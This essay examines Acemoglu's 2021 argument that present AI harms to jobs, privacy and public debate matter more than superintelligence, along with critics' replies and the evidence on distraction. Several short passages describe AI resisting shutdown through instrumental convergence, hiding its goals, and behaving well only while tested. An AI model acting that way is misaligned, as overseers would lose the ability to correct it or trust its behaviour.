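# Daron Acemoglu's "The AI we should fear is already here" and its case against worrying about superintelligence

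## What Acemoglu argued in 2021

"The AI we should fear is already here" is an opinion article that the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote for The Washington Post in July 2021. He argued that artificial intelligence was already damaging jobs, civil liberties and democratic politics, and that people should deal with this damage instead of worrying about a future machine intelligence that might escape human control. By 29 July, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) had released a reading of a hostile reply by the blogger Scott Alexander. The contrast between present harms and a speculative catastrophe has since become standard in public argument about AI.

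Acemoglu had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1993. In 2005 he won the John Bates Clark Medal, the American Economic Association's prize for the best economist under 40, and in 2019 MIT made him an Institute Professor, its highest faculty honour. He was best known to the public for his work with James Robinson and Simon Johnson on how political institutions shape a country's growth, for which the three shared a Nobel prize in 2024. His research on automation mattered more for the article. According to MIT News' *Daron Acemoglu named Institute Professor* (2019), he had shown in a series of papers that automation, robots and AI can reduce employment and wages unless other innovations raise workers' productivity.

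In mid-2021, ChatGPT was sixteen months away, and most people met AI as software that ranked their posts, recommended films or recognised their faces. The most impressive systems had few users. GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but stumbled over simple arithmetic, and DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicted the shapes of proteins. The economic historian Aaron Benanav, writing that year in Boston Review's *Technology Is Unlikely to Create Shared Prosperity*, thought that even the most advanced AI could not do most of what people do, and that more processing power would not fix this. Acemoglu's low opinion of AI's abilities was therefore ordinary for its time. His view has since shifted, and he told Fortune (2026) that only someone with their head in the sand could still take AI for a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together without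 understanding them.

### The worry he wanted people to drop

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or ranking posts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, including those that need judgment, and superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In arguments about AI the term usually means extinction, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose limiting it mainly to that meaning. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

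Acemoglu named four people who had warned about superintelligence: the technology entrepreneurs Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He called such people "AI detractors", but the label fits badly, since Musk had co-founded OpenAI and Russell had co-written the standard university textbook on AI. Gates had also considered nearer changes. Answering questions on Reddit in 2015, he said he expected machines to do many of people's jobs first, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern only some decades later.

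Russell gave the fullest version of the worry about superintelligence in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. It starts from how hard it is to write down exactly what people want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then he could no longer eat. An AI system with a badly specified goal would likewise deliver what its makers asked for instead of what they meant. With a weak system this is a nuisance, because people notice the mistake and correct it.

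Swoboda and colleagues explain why attempts to correct a strong AI system may fail. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had raised another possibility, that an AI able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it and might soon far surpass its makers. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could then foresee and block attempts to stop it. Each of these steps is disputable, but none requires malice. Acemoglu's phrase "evil super-intelligence" suggests a film villain, whereas Russell is concerned about a very competent machine with the wrong instructions.

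### The argument in numbered premises

Acemoglu did not number his steps. In order, they run like this:

1. Almost all progress in AI so far has come in narrow tasks and has little to do with AGI. (Stated.)
2. Narrow AI already harms workers, people under surveillance or before the courts, and democratic debate. (Stated.)
3. These harms follow from choices about how to develop and use AI, and society can change those choices. (Stated, though briefly.)
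4. Worry about superintelligence gets in the way of dealing with these harms. (Unstated; the reader must supply it.)

Conclusion: people should stop worrying about superintelligence. (Stated.)

To support the first premise, Acemoglu wrote that progress had "concentrated on narrow tasks" and that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. Both remarks describe AI as it was in 2021. They support a forecast only if we assume that work on narrow tasks does not lead towards general ability, and GPT-3 had already put that assumption in some doubt. OpenAI trained it on a single narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, but it could also translate, summarise and write simple code.

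On the second premise, MIT News's notice of the article lists effects on the labour market, the criminal justice system and democratic discourse. Acemoglu spent most of the article on employment, where he called the effect the "most ominous" and cited a study of his own on AI adoption and hiring. His example of surveillance was China's monitoring of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's west.

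The article is a call to action as well as a complaint because of its third premise, that people can steer AI. Acemoglu asked whether AI would go on displacing and monitoring people, or whether society would steer it "toward complementing and augmenting human capabilities". He wanted society and government to oversee the technology, prevent its misuse and regulate its effects on the economy and democracy.

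In his closing sentence, Acemoglu wrote that "the best way to reverse this trend" is to recognise the harm AI is doing to people now and to stop worrying about superintelligence. Stopping the worry would help only if the worry itself does harm, and he did not say what that harm is. The simplest guess is that attention is scarce, so legislators who spend time on rogue machines have less time for displaced workers.

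Critics writing in 2023 and 2024 were more specific. Swoboda and colleagues grouped their claims as the "Distraction Argument". These critics claimed that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and draws political leaders towards legislating for AI that does not yet exist. These are causal claims that evidence could support or undermine. Even if evidence supported them, the argument would establish only that the worry distracts people. Concluding that people should stop worrying requires a further judgment that the distraction does more harm than the worry could ever prevent.

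A shorter version of the argument omits the fourth premise and reasons directly from the first: AI is nowhere near AGI, so superintelligence is not worth worrying about. This version needs two more premises, that AGI is far off and that a far-off danger calls for no preparation. It also makes the long middle of the article, on jobs and surveillance, irrelevant to the conclusion, which is a reason to prefer the reading that includes the fourth premise. Alexander, who quoted the main passages in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, was less charitable and saw only an inference from danger now to no danger later.

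### A different story about danger

"The AI we should fear is already here" describes the damage from AI as gradual and well under way, rather than as a single future catastrophe caused by a machine that nobody can control. In Acemoglu's account, employers hire fewer people, police forces buy facial recognition cameras, and social networks promote whatever keeps their users online. No single event in this process would prompt anyone to sound an alarm. The people responsible are employers, officials and technology companies, so the remedy is political. Alignment research would not help a worker whose employer has replaced her with software that works as the employer intended.

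Many others have framed the issue this way. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), most commentators who dismissed catastrophic long-term risks from AI thought there were plenty of short-term ones to worry about instead. In November 2025 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told an audience in Lisbon that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. Her list is close to Acemoglu's from four years earlier. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her in support of governing demonstrable harms first.

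The contrast ties narrow AI to limited harm in the present and superintelligence to catastrophe in the future, but some dangers fit neither description, including mass death from the misuse of narrow AI. Swoboda and colleagues treat the deliberate misuse of AI as a path to extinction separate from AI with the wrong goals. They cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues, who took what was a narrow AI system by Acemoglu's standard, designed to create therapeutic molecules, and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons.

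### The longer case in Boston Review

Acemoglu had argued for his second and third premises at greater length that spring, in the lead essay of a Boston Review forum on AI. The essay, "AI's Future Doesn't Have to Be Dystopian", appears in the magazine's *Redesigning AI*. It drew ten replies from economists, computer scientists, labour activists and others. In *From the Editors*, the magazine introduced the forum by saying that the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control, had not arrived, but that sophisticated machine-learning algorithms had.

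Acemoglu argued against people who shared his fears but thought the outcome inevitable, and against people who would leave the direction of AI to the market. He answered the first group by describing what else AI could do. Developers were using it to automate grading, but the same technology could help teachers adapt material to different pupils in real time, which would create new tasks for teachers and raise demand for them. He saw similar opportunities for nurses and technicians, and for manual workers who could use augmented reality to work more precisely with robots. Methods such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, could protect privacy, though commercial products made little use of them. His general remedy, which he called "redirecting AI", was to use policy to steer AI towards helping workers and citizens and away from replacing and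 monitoring them.

Acemoglu's answer to the market's defenders, reprinted in MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*, begins with total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the United States, TFP grew by close to 2% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only a little above 0.5% a year over the three decades before he wrote. If the market were picking the best technologies, he argued, growth should have been faster. He thought it might pick badly partly because firms do not collect the higher wages that workers earn from technologies that create new tasks, and so invest too little in them. Firms also invest too much in technologies that harm others, such as face recognition sold to repressive governments, because the loss of liberty falls on other people. Researchers, meanwhile, tend to crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even where another would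 be more productive.

He also did not think governments could leave the market alone and then tax the winners to compensate the losers. He argued that shared prosperity had rested mainly on good jobs, with redistribution as a support. He pointed to the Nordic countries, where unions and employers set wages for a whole industry. A firm there that raises its productivity keeps the gain as profit, which gives it a strong incentive to invest.

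Benanav used slow productivity growth as evidence against Acemoglu. He argued that if firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, output per hour should be rising fast. In US manufacturing it grew by 0.6% a year between 2010 and 2019, against 3.1% between 1950 and 1973. Benanav blamed the shortage of good jobs on slow growth in the whole economy, which he thought redirecting AI would not fix. Acemoglu had relied on a different measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which can stay flat when firms replace workers with machines that cost about as much. Output per hour in those firms should still rise. Benanav's argument seems stronger for manufacturing as a whole in the 2010s, although an average can hide displacement in particular firms, and he granted that there was some.

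The economist Daniel Susskind, also in Boston Review, accepted that automation was a serious threat but objected to Acemoglu's remedy of redirecting AI. Acemoglu had drawn an analogy with climate change, where governments have to cut emissions and also adapt to the warming that comes anyway. Redirecting AI is like cutting emissions, but it leaves out adaptation. Susskind wanted plans in case redirection fails and perhaps 15 or 20 percent of people are out of work, and he suggested a state job guarantee as one of them.

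In a working paper later that year, *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) repeated that the harms do not lie in the nature of the technology, and traced them to its use "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens". He added that promoting competition between companies might not be enough to contain them. He was more guarded about the extent of the damage than in the Post, where he had written that AI was doing tangible harm "right now". In the paper's abstract he conceded that there is "no conclusive evidence" that the harms are imminent or substantial. He studied them anyway because they might become hard or impossible to reverse once they had fully arrived, which is close to Russell's reason for working on superintelligence before anyone has built it.

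## The harms he said were already here: lost jobs, surveillance and damaged public debate

Acemoglu's second premise in *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021) was that narrow AI already does serious harm, and most of his case for it concerned jobs. Median wages in the United States had stagnated since the 1980s, and he attributed the decline of good jobs in that period to automation and offshoring. He did not blame AI for starting the decline, but he claimed that AI was speeding it up and did more damage because it was not very good.

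### Why a mediocre machine can be worse for workers

Acemoglu's argument about jobs rests on a model he developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they treat production as a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines. When a machine takes over a task, demand for labour falls, which they call the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, and people spend some of the savings on things that workers still make, which raises demand for labour elsewhere. They call this the productivity effect. Demand also rises when technology creates new tasks for people. They attributed the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, combined with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

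The quality of the machine matters. Suppose a worker does a job for $100. A machine that does it for $97 frees $3 to spend elsewhere, while one that does it for $40 frees $60, though both remove the same job. The $97 machine is so-so automation, which is just good enough to replace workers but too weak to raise productivity much. Acemoglu and Restrepo thought that popular debate was wrong to fear "brilliant" machines rather than so-so ones.

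The slides for *Harms of AI*, which Acemoglu presented in October 2021, contain the mathematics. In the simplest version, each task takes a fixed share of total spending and the amount of capital does not change. Automating another 1% of all tasks then changes wages, in percent, by about:

ln(cost with a worker ÷ cost with a machine) − 1 ÷ (share of tasks that people do)

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is displacement. If people do 60% of tasks, the second term is about 1.67. The $97 machine then lowers wages by 1.6% and the $40 machine by 0.75%. A machine would raise wages only if it did the job for less than about $19. Workers do better if cheaper production attracts new investment. Where a minimum wage keeps pay from falling, employers cut jobs instead.

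The effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on how good AI is. In the article, Acemoglu wrote that AI was poor even at recognising faces and understanding language, so it took jobs without producing the savings that would create others. He called this a "double whammy" for labour. He allowed that the optimists would have a point if AI were "truly spectacular". In August 2026 he told Fortune that the best models were making real advances in comprehension, coding and mathematics, but that fear of future job loss was still reasonable. Both opinions are consistent with the model, since better AI saves more money on each task but also takes over more tasks.

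### The study behind the "1 percent"

Acemoglu's main evidence in the Post was his own finding that when firms increase their use of AI by 1%, they cut hiring by about 1%. The journal version of the research, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, came out the following spring. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) had no direct record of which firms used AI, so they inferred it from job advertisements, since a workplace that advertises for machine-learning specialists is probably adopting AI. Their data covered nearly all online vacancies in the United States from 2010 to 2018.

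They measured each workplace's exposure to AI by how far the jobs it advertised in 2010–12 consisted of tasks that AI could do, according to three existing indices. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else could mislead, because a thriving firm may hire AI specialists and many other people at the same time. They left out the information technology and business services sectors, which mostly supply AI to others.

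They compared workplaces one standard deviation apart in exposure, roughly the gap between finance and mining. On the index they trusted most, the more exposed workplace posted about 15% more AI vacancies and 14% fewer non-AI vacancies. The fall in hiring came only after 2014, when AI recruitment was taking off, which fits their explanation. But when they compared workplaces within the same firm, the 14% difference shrank to about 5%. A second index gave less stable results, and the third showed no consistent fall.

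The "1 percent" probably comes from dividing the 14% by the 15%. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues did the same calculation with the within-firm estimates and got a 3% fall in hiring for a 10% rise in AI adoption, about a third of the figure in the Post. They added that workplaces that adopted more AI tended to hire more people. The negative figure applies only to adoption that follows from a workplace's mix of tasks, and that mix explained under 2% of the variation in AI recruitment. Acemoglu's sentence in the Post was therefore misleading as a description of firms in general.

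Acemoglu also left out half of the result. *AI and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2020), the working paper available when he wrote the article, had found no discernible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Scott Alexander quoted this finding in Astral Codex Ten. He thought the omission especially damaging because Acemoglu was telling readers to worry about visible harms rather than speculative ones, which is unpersuasive if the main harm is not yet visible.

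Alexander was right about the omission, though the two findings are compatible. If a workplace exposed to AI hires fewer people and its rivals hire more, total employment may not change. The effect may also have been too small to detect. In a rough calculation that they said to treat with caution, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that AI had cut hiring for non-AI jobs by about 1% in finance and slightly less in manufacturing. Their industry data ended in 2016, before most of the growth in AI. In 2021, then, there was decent evidence that AI was displacing people in some workplaces, but no evidence that it was reducing total employment in the country.

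### Jobs since 2021

The evidence for a wider effect is stronger now, mainly for young people and office workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. They found a 13% relative decline in employment after late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, the distinction Acemoglu had wanted policy to act on.

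Office employment as a whole has also weakened. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports an analysis by Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. He studied the sectors he calls the white-collar core, which employ about 20% of US workers and produce more than 40% of output. Employment in these sectors had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022, while private employment elsewhere had risen by 4.1%. During the 2010s, the white-collar core added an average of 569,000 jobs a year.

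AI can hardly have started the decline, because employment peaked in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists causes besides automation, including companies correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Even without AI, the growth of the 2010s might not have continued.

Other economists have found that the losses and gains roughly cancel out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues used firms' historical links to the universities where they recruit to separate the effect of AI from other reasons firms grow or shrink. They found that AI strongly replaced labour in particular tasks, but firms that adopted it became more productive and hired more people for other work, so total employment changed only modestly. The New York Fed reports that many more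 firms in its district are retraining workers in exposed occupations than are cutting hiring. It adds that one task AI cannot do may be enough to keep a whole occupation from being automated.

These findings fit Acemoglu's general model better than his 2021 diagnosis. White-collar output kept growing while employment fell, so productivity in those sectors rose, and so-so automation would not have raised it much. Jobs grew elsewhere, as one would expect if savings from AI were creating demand, although many other things could explain that growth. It does little for graduates looking for a first office job, who may not be able to do the jobs that are growing.

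### Watching workers and citizens

Acemoglu argued that monitoring at work can shift money from workers to employers. An employer who cannot see how hard people work may pay them more than the going rate, so that they have something to lose if they slack. Cameras and tracking software let the employer pay less. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu reasoned that part of the employer's gain is the worker's loss, so firms will buy more monitoring than is good for society. His usual example was Amazon. In a talk that December, covered in Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks*, he said that the company used AI to make warehouse staff work harder and had higher injury rates than other firms. He also said that Amazon paid much better, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that monitoring lowers pay, unless the extra money compensates people for the harder work.

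He also argued that the low price people accept for their data is poor evidence that they do not value privacy. Suppose two people are so alike that information about one reveals almost everything about the other. The first cares little about privacy and sells her data to a platform. The second cares a great deal, but he now has almost nothing left to protect, so he will sell cheaply too. Once the platform knows this, it can offer the first person less. In the extreme case, both give up their data for nothing.

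The worst example in the article was the monitoring of the Uyghurs, which is well documented. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a mobile app that police in Xinjiang used and found that the system behind it flagged people for lawful behaviour such as avoiding their neighbours or using too much electricity. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for checking the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people against police records.

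It is harder to establish whether such technology keeps governments in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues matched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. Good weather normally brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years. Repression seems to have helped the industry as well as the government, which counts against the view that innovation weakens autocrats.

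The evidence on bail and sentencing is less one-sided. ProPublica (2016), in *Machine Bias*, examined a risk score called COMPAS in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. But Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated from New York City records that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants on bail by up to 25% while jailing no more people than judges did. That was a simulation, and a court might use the same algorithm badly. Acemoglu's remark that algorithms inherit existing biases leaves open whether they do worse than the people they advise.

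### Public debate

Acemoglu wrote in the Post that AI was "warping public discourse on social media". In *Harms of AI* he argued that people check a story less carefully when it agrees with what they already believe. Those who do check may find that the story is false and not share it, which reduces activity on the platform. A platform that earns money from activity therefore profits from showing people stories they won't question and surrounding them with others who share their views. He also thought that political conversation depends on trust between people who know each other, and that gossip crowds it out when strangers compete for attention.

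Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Science*. They gave about 1,250 users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms down for some users and up for others. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about two points in the second. The shift was small, but the researchers compared it to about three years of ordinary change in the United States.

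The result shows that ranking can affect hostility, but not that it has made democracies work worse. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), also in *Science*, replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in polarisation. A chronological feed can still be full of angry posts, which may explain the different results.

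Chatbots have since added a form of influence that Acemoglu did not discuss in 2021. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants were paid, though, and few voters would have a full political argument with a chatbot otherwise.

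### Collective knowledge

In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu briefly noted that people learn from routine work how to do work that needs judgment, so leaving the routine part to AI could make them worse at the rest. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) developed the idea in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, extending it from one person's skills to everything a community knows.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which anyone can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor needs to understand bonds and shares, but she also needs to know how much risk she can bear. When she studies the question, she learns about both and adds a little to general knowledge. She gets no reward for that contribution, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to study. If an AI agent gives her accurate advice about her own situation, she studies less and decides just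 as well, or better. But as everyone else does the same, the general knowledge that both people and AI draw on begins to shrink.

A society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as the accuracy of AI advice stays below a threshold. Beyond that threshold, if people readily cut their effort, general knowledge falls to zero wherever it started. Society is therefore best off with AI advice of limited accuracy, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making the advice less precise. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people know help in every case. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a related paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing specialised local AI systems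 with a single global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one question.

This model attributes the harm to AI being too good, whereas Acemoglu's complaint in 2021 was that it was not good enough. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well. The evidence so far bears only on the model's first step, because a drop in questions on a website does not show that programmers know less.

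The model's assumptions are also open to challenge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who never overlap with the next, and argues that adding an older generation would change the main results. Another doubtful assumption is that all new general knowledge begins with human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI also generates knowledge, and there the stock of general knowledge falls to a level above zero. That level matters more now that AI is proving theorems, which Acemoglu told Fortune was "really great".

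### Electricity and the printing press

Alexander objected more broadly in Astral Codex Ten that one could make every charge in the article against older technologies. He argued that any technology with many uses makes bad people more efficient along with everyone else. Electricity put lamplighters out of work, and it powers the cameras and fences in Xinjiang. The printing press, radio and television all carried propaganda.

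Acemoglu's article partly answers the objection that these harms are not specific to AI. He wrote that AI affects human judgment, which other technologies typically had not, and that people could develop it in many different directions. Surveillance supports the first point. Electricity lets a police force run a million cameras, but somebody still has to watch the footage, and facial recognition removes much of that limit. The vacancies study also offers a little support. When Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for exposure to ordinary software, it had no consistent relationship with hiring, and their estimate for AI hardly changed. The objection is stronger for public debate, since printing changed what people believed at least as much as ranked feeds have.

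Alexander also questioned Acemoglu's remedy of oversight. He pointed out that the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would have been glad to exercise "oversight" of printing, and that Chinese surveillance is a kind of government oversight. In his slides for *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu says that regulation should reduce the power of governments as well as companies. This answers Alexander's objection in principle, but a government that wants to watch its citizens will not pass such a law, and Acemoglu did not explain who would.

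Alexander suggested that new technologies usually have bad side effects, are probably worth having anyway, and deserve some effort to limit the damage. He did not claim that electricity's harms show AI is harmless, and they don't. Acemoglu would accept most of Alexander's view, but he is less willing to assume that the benefits will outweigh the damage unless somebody changes the direction in which companies are taking AI.

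## Do present harms give a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence?

Even if Acemoglu was right about every harm in *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021), superintelligence could still be worth worrying about, as Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten the same month. He imagined someone who hears that climate change could cause mass famine by 2100, answers that it is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about famine. He complained that Acemoglu's article had no argument against fearing superintelligence except that AI does bad things now.

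That is slightly unfair, because Acemoglu had also written that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. But that remark was about AI in 2021, and it gave no reason to expect later systems to be harmless.

Alexander said he did not speak for the x-risk community, the loose group of researchers and writers who prioritize existential risk from AI. He said the people who do speak for it care a great deal about present harms and keep offering alliances to those who work on them. He himself found much of the research on present harms unconvincing.

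### The climate comparison

Alexander later answered his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One of them, Eugene Norman, objected to the comparison with climate change. He wrote that nobody disputes that climate change now leads to more climate change later, because the future problem is the present one accelerated. But narrow AI might never lead to superintelligence, and Norman was sure it would not, because he believed algorithms do not become self-aware.

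Alexander replied that self-awareness did not matter, because computers without it already beat people at chess and Go. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander added that even if you proved that a submarine does not truly swim, it could still fire a nuclear missile at you.

Alexander also doubted that narrow and general AI are as distinct as Norman assumed. A formula for deciding parole will never do anything else, but a program that learns can often learn more than one thing. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It could not have learned to design rockets that way, so it was neither entirely narrow nor fully general. Alexander expected such programs to learn more and more kinds of tasks, though he acknowledged that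 they might get stuck, perhaps because of problems with motivation and attention.

Norman was right that the cases differ. A hurricane made worse by warming is evidence of worse to come, while a biased parole score is no evidence that anyone will build a superintelligence. But Alexander was criticizing the inference that AI will be safe later because it does harm now, and that inference fails whether or not narrow AI leads to anything else. Norman's objection is about how likely superintelligence is, and his confidence on that point looks much less reasonable now that a single AI model can write software and prove theorems.

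### A new kind of actor

Another reader, Chris Thomas, compared algorithms to the street punks Batman beats up, who are always working for somebody else. The comparison is fair for facial recognition, where a police officer decides whom to watch and a law can restrain the officer.

Alexander thought superintelligence would be different because it would be "an entirely new class of actor, whose ethics we have only partial control over". Rules about who may use a machine do little good if the machine pursues something that none of its users wanted. He thought this difference made it fair for some people to worry about superintelligence separately, though he did not think everyone had to.

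Some research helps with both present harms and the long-term threat. Alexander's example was interpretability, the study of how an AI system reaches its outputs. It could reveal how a parole algorithm scores a prisoner, and it might one day reveal whether an AGI is concealing its real goals. A reader called Lizard Man partly agreed. He thought that fixing today's problems would certainly teach people something about the long-term threat, but that work on the long-term threat might not help with today's problems, so he preferred to spend his time and money on the latter.

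Alexander agreed that it is hard to fix a problem before you have examples of it, but he pointed out that many researchers deliberately create small versions of future problems in the laboratory. In one case, an AI system learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test and then went back to misbehaving. He would rather study that behaviour in a toy system than in one that runs weapons. He also thought some precautions took little effort if people took them early. Programmers in 1970 could have seen that storing years as two digits would cause trouble, even though they could not have foreseen the computers of 2000.

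Concerns about present harms and about superintelligence overlap least on jobs, where Acemoglu saw the most harm. On that subject, he could fairly say that the x-risk community was working on something else. But to argue that the community should therefore stop, he would have to show that its work leaves displaced workers worse off.

### Is there only so much worry to go round?

Some of Alexander's readers tried to repair the argument by suggesting that the public has a limited interest in AI, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons. Others have made the same case since. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. In September 2026, Natasha Lennard complained in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying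 Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich.

Alexander answered his readers the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. He asked how they would react to being told to worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war. Both suggestions sound odd. Concern about one kind of police abuse tends to increase concern about the other, so the two are what economists call complements. Unrelated causes compete for newspaper space only weakly, as vineyards and space programmes compete for labour. Acemoglu's argument works only if near-term and long-term AI risk are substitutes, so that more concern about one means less about the other. Alexander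 could think of hardly any other pair of causes that people treat as substitutes.

He thought the argument was more plausible when applied to money, but still wrong in this case. The money for long-term AI safety came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk. If the fund gave up on AI, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, not on helping displaced workers.

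How odd a sentence sounds is weak evidence about how people divide their attention. Health economists do argue over whether donors' spending on HIV has crowded out work on other diseases. Alexander's point about money concerned private donors in 2021 and does not cover legislators, who have limited time for AI issues of any kind.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström treats it as an empirical question whether concern about AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics. If the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, any attention that safety gains is taken from ethics. But alarm about safety might also increase the total, and ethics could end up with more than before. He cites a study by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in 2023, after two open letters had put extinction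 in the headlines. Häggström warns that the growth could have other causes. One obvious candidate is the popularity of ChatGPT, which made every question about AI more prominent. He also discloses that his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety.

### Three experiments on distraction

An experiment can separate these causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone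 would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Those who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability of causing a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not lower their ratings of AI's capability of causing immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be chance given the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

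One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after the same correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title. One group read only stories about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi do not discuss whether this made them worry less about extinction.

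A survey experiment cannot show what happens to funding or legislation. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI cannot spend the same afternoon on warehouse surveillance. Five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, or of lobbying by companies that would rather discuss the distant future. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in the institutions that set agendas and hand out money.

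There is less evidence about institutions, but one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has said he was wrong about distraction, both in individuals and in the coalitions that lobby for policy. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes him in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Narayanan gave President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early case of the ethics and safety camps benefiting from each other despite their reluctance to work together. Mowshowitz, who belongs to the x-risk community, thinks any damage now falls on the safety camp, because hostility to AI ethics in Washington has made "safety" a suspect word and extinction harder to discuss. Both men are giving their impressions of politics, not measurements.

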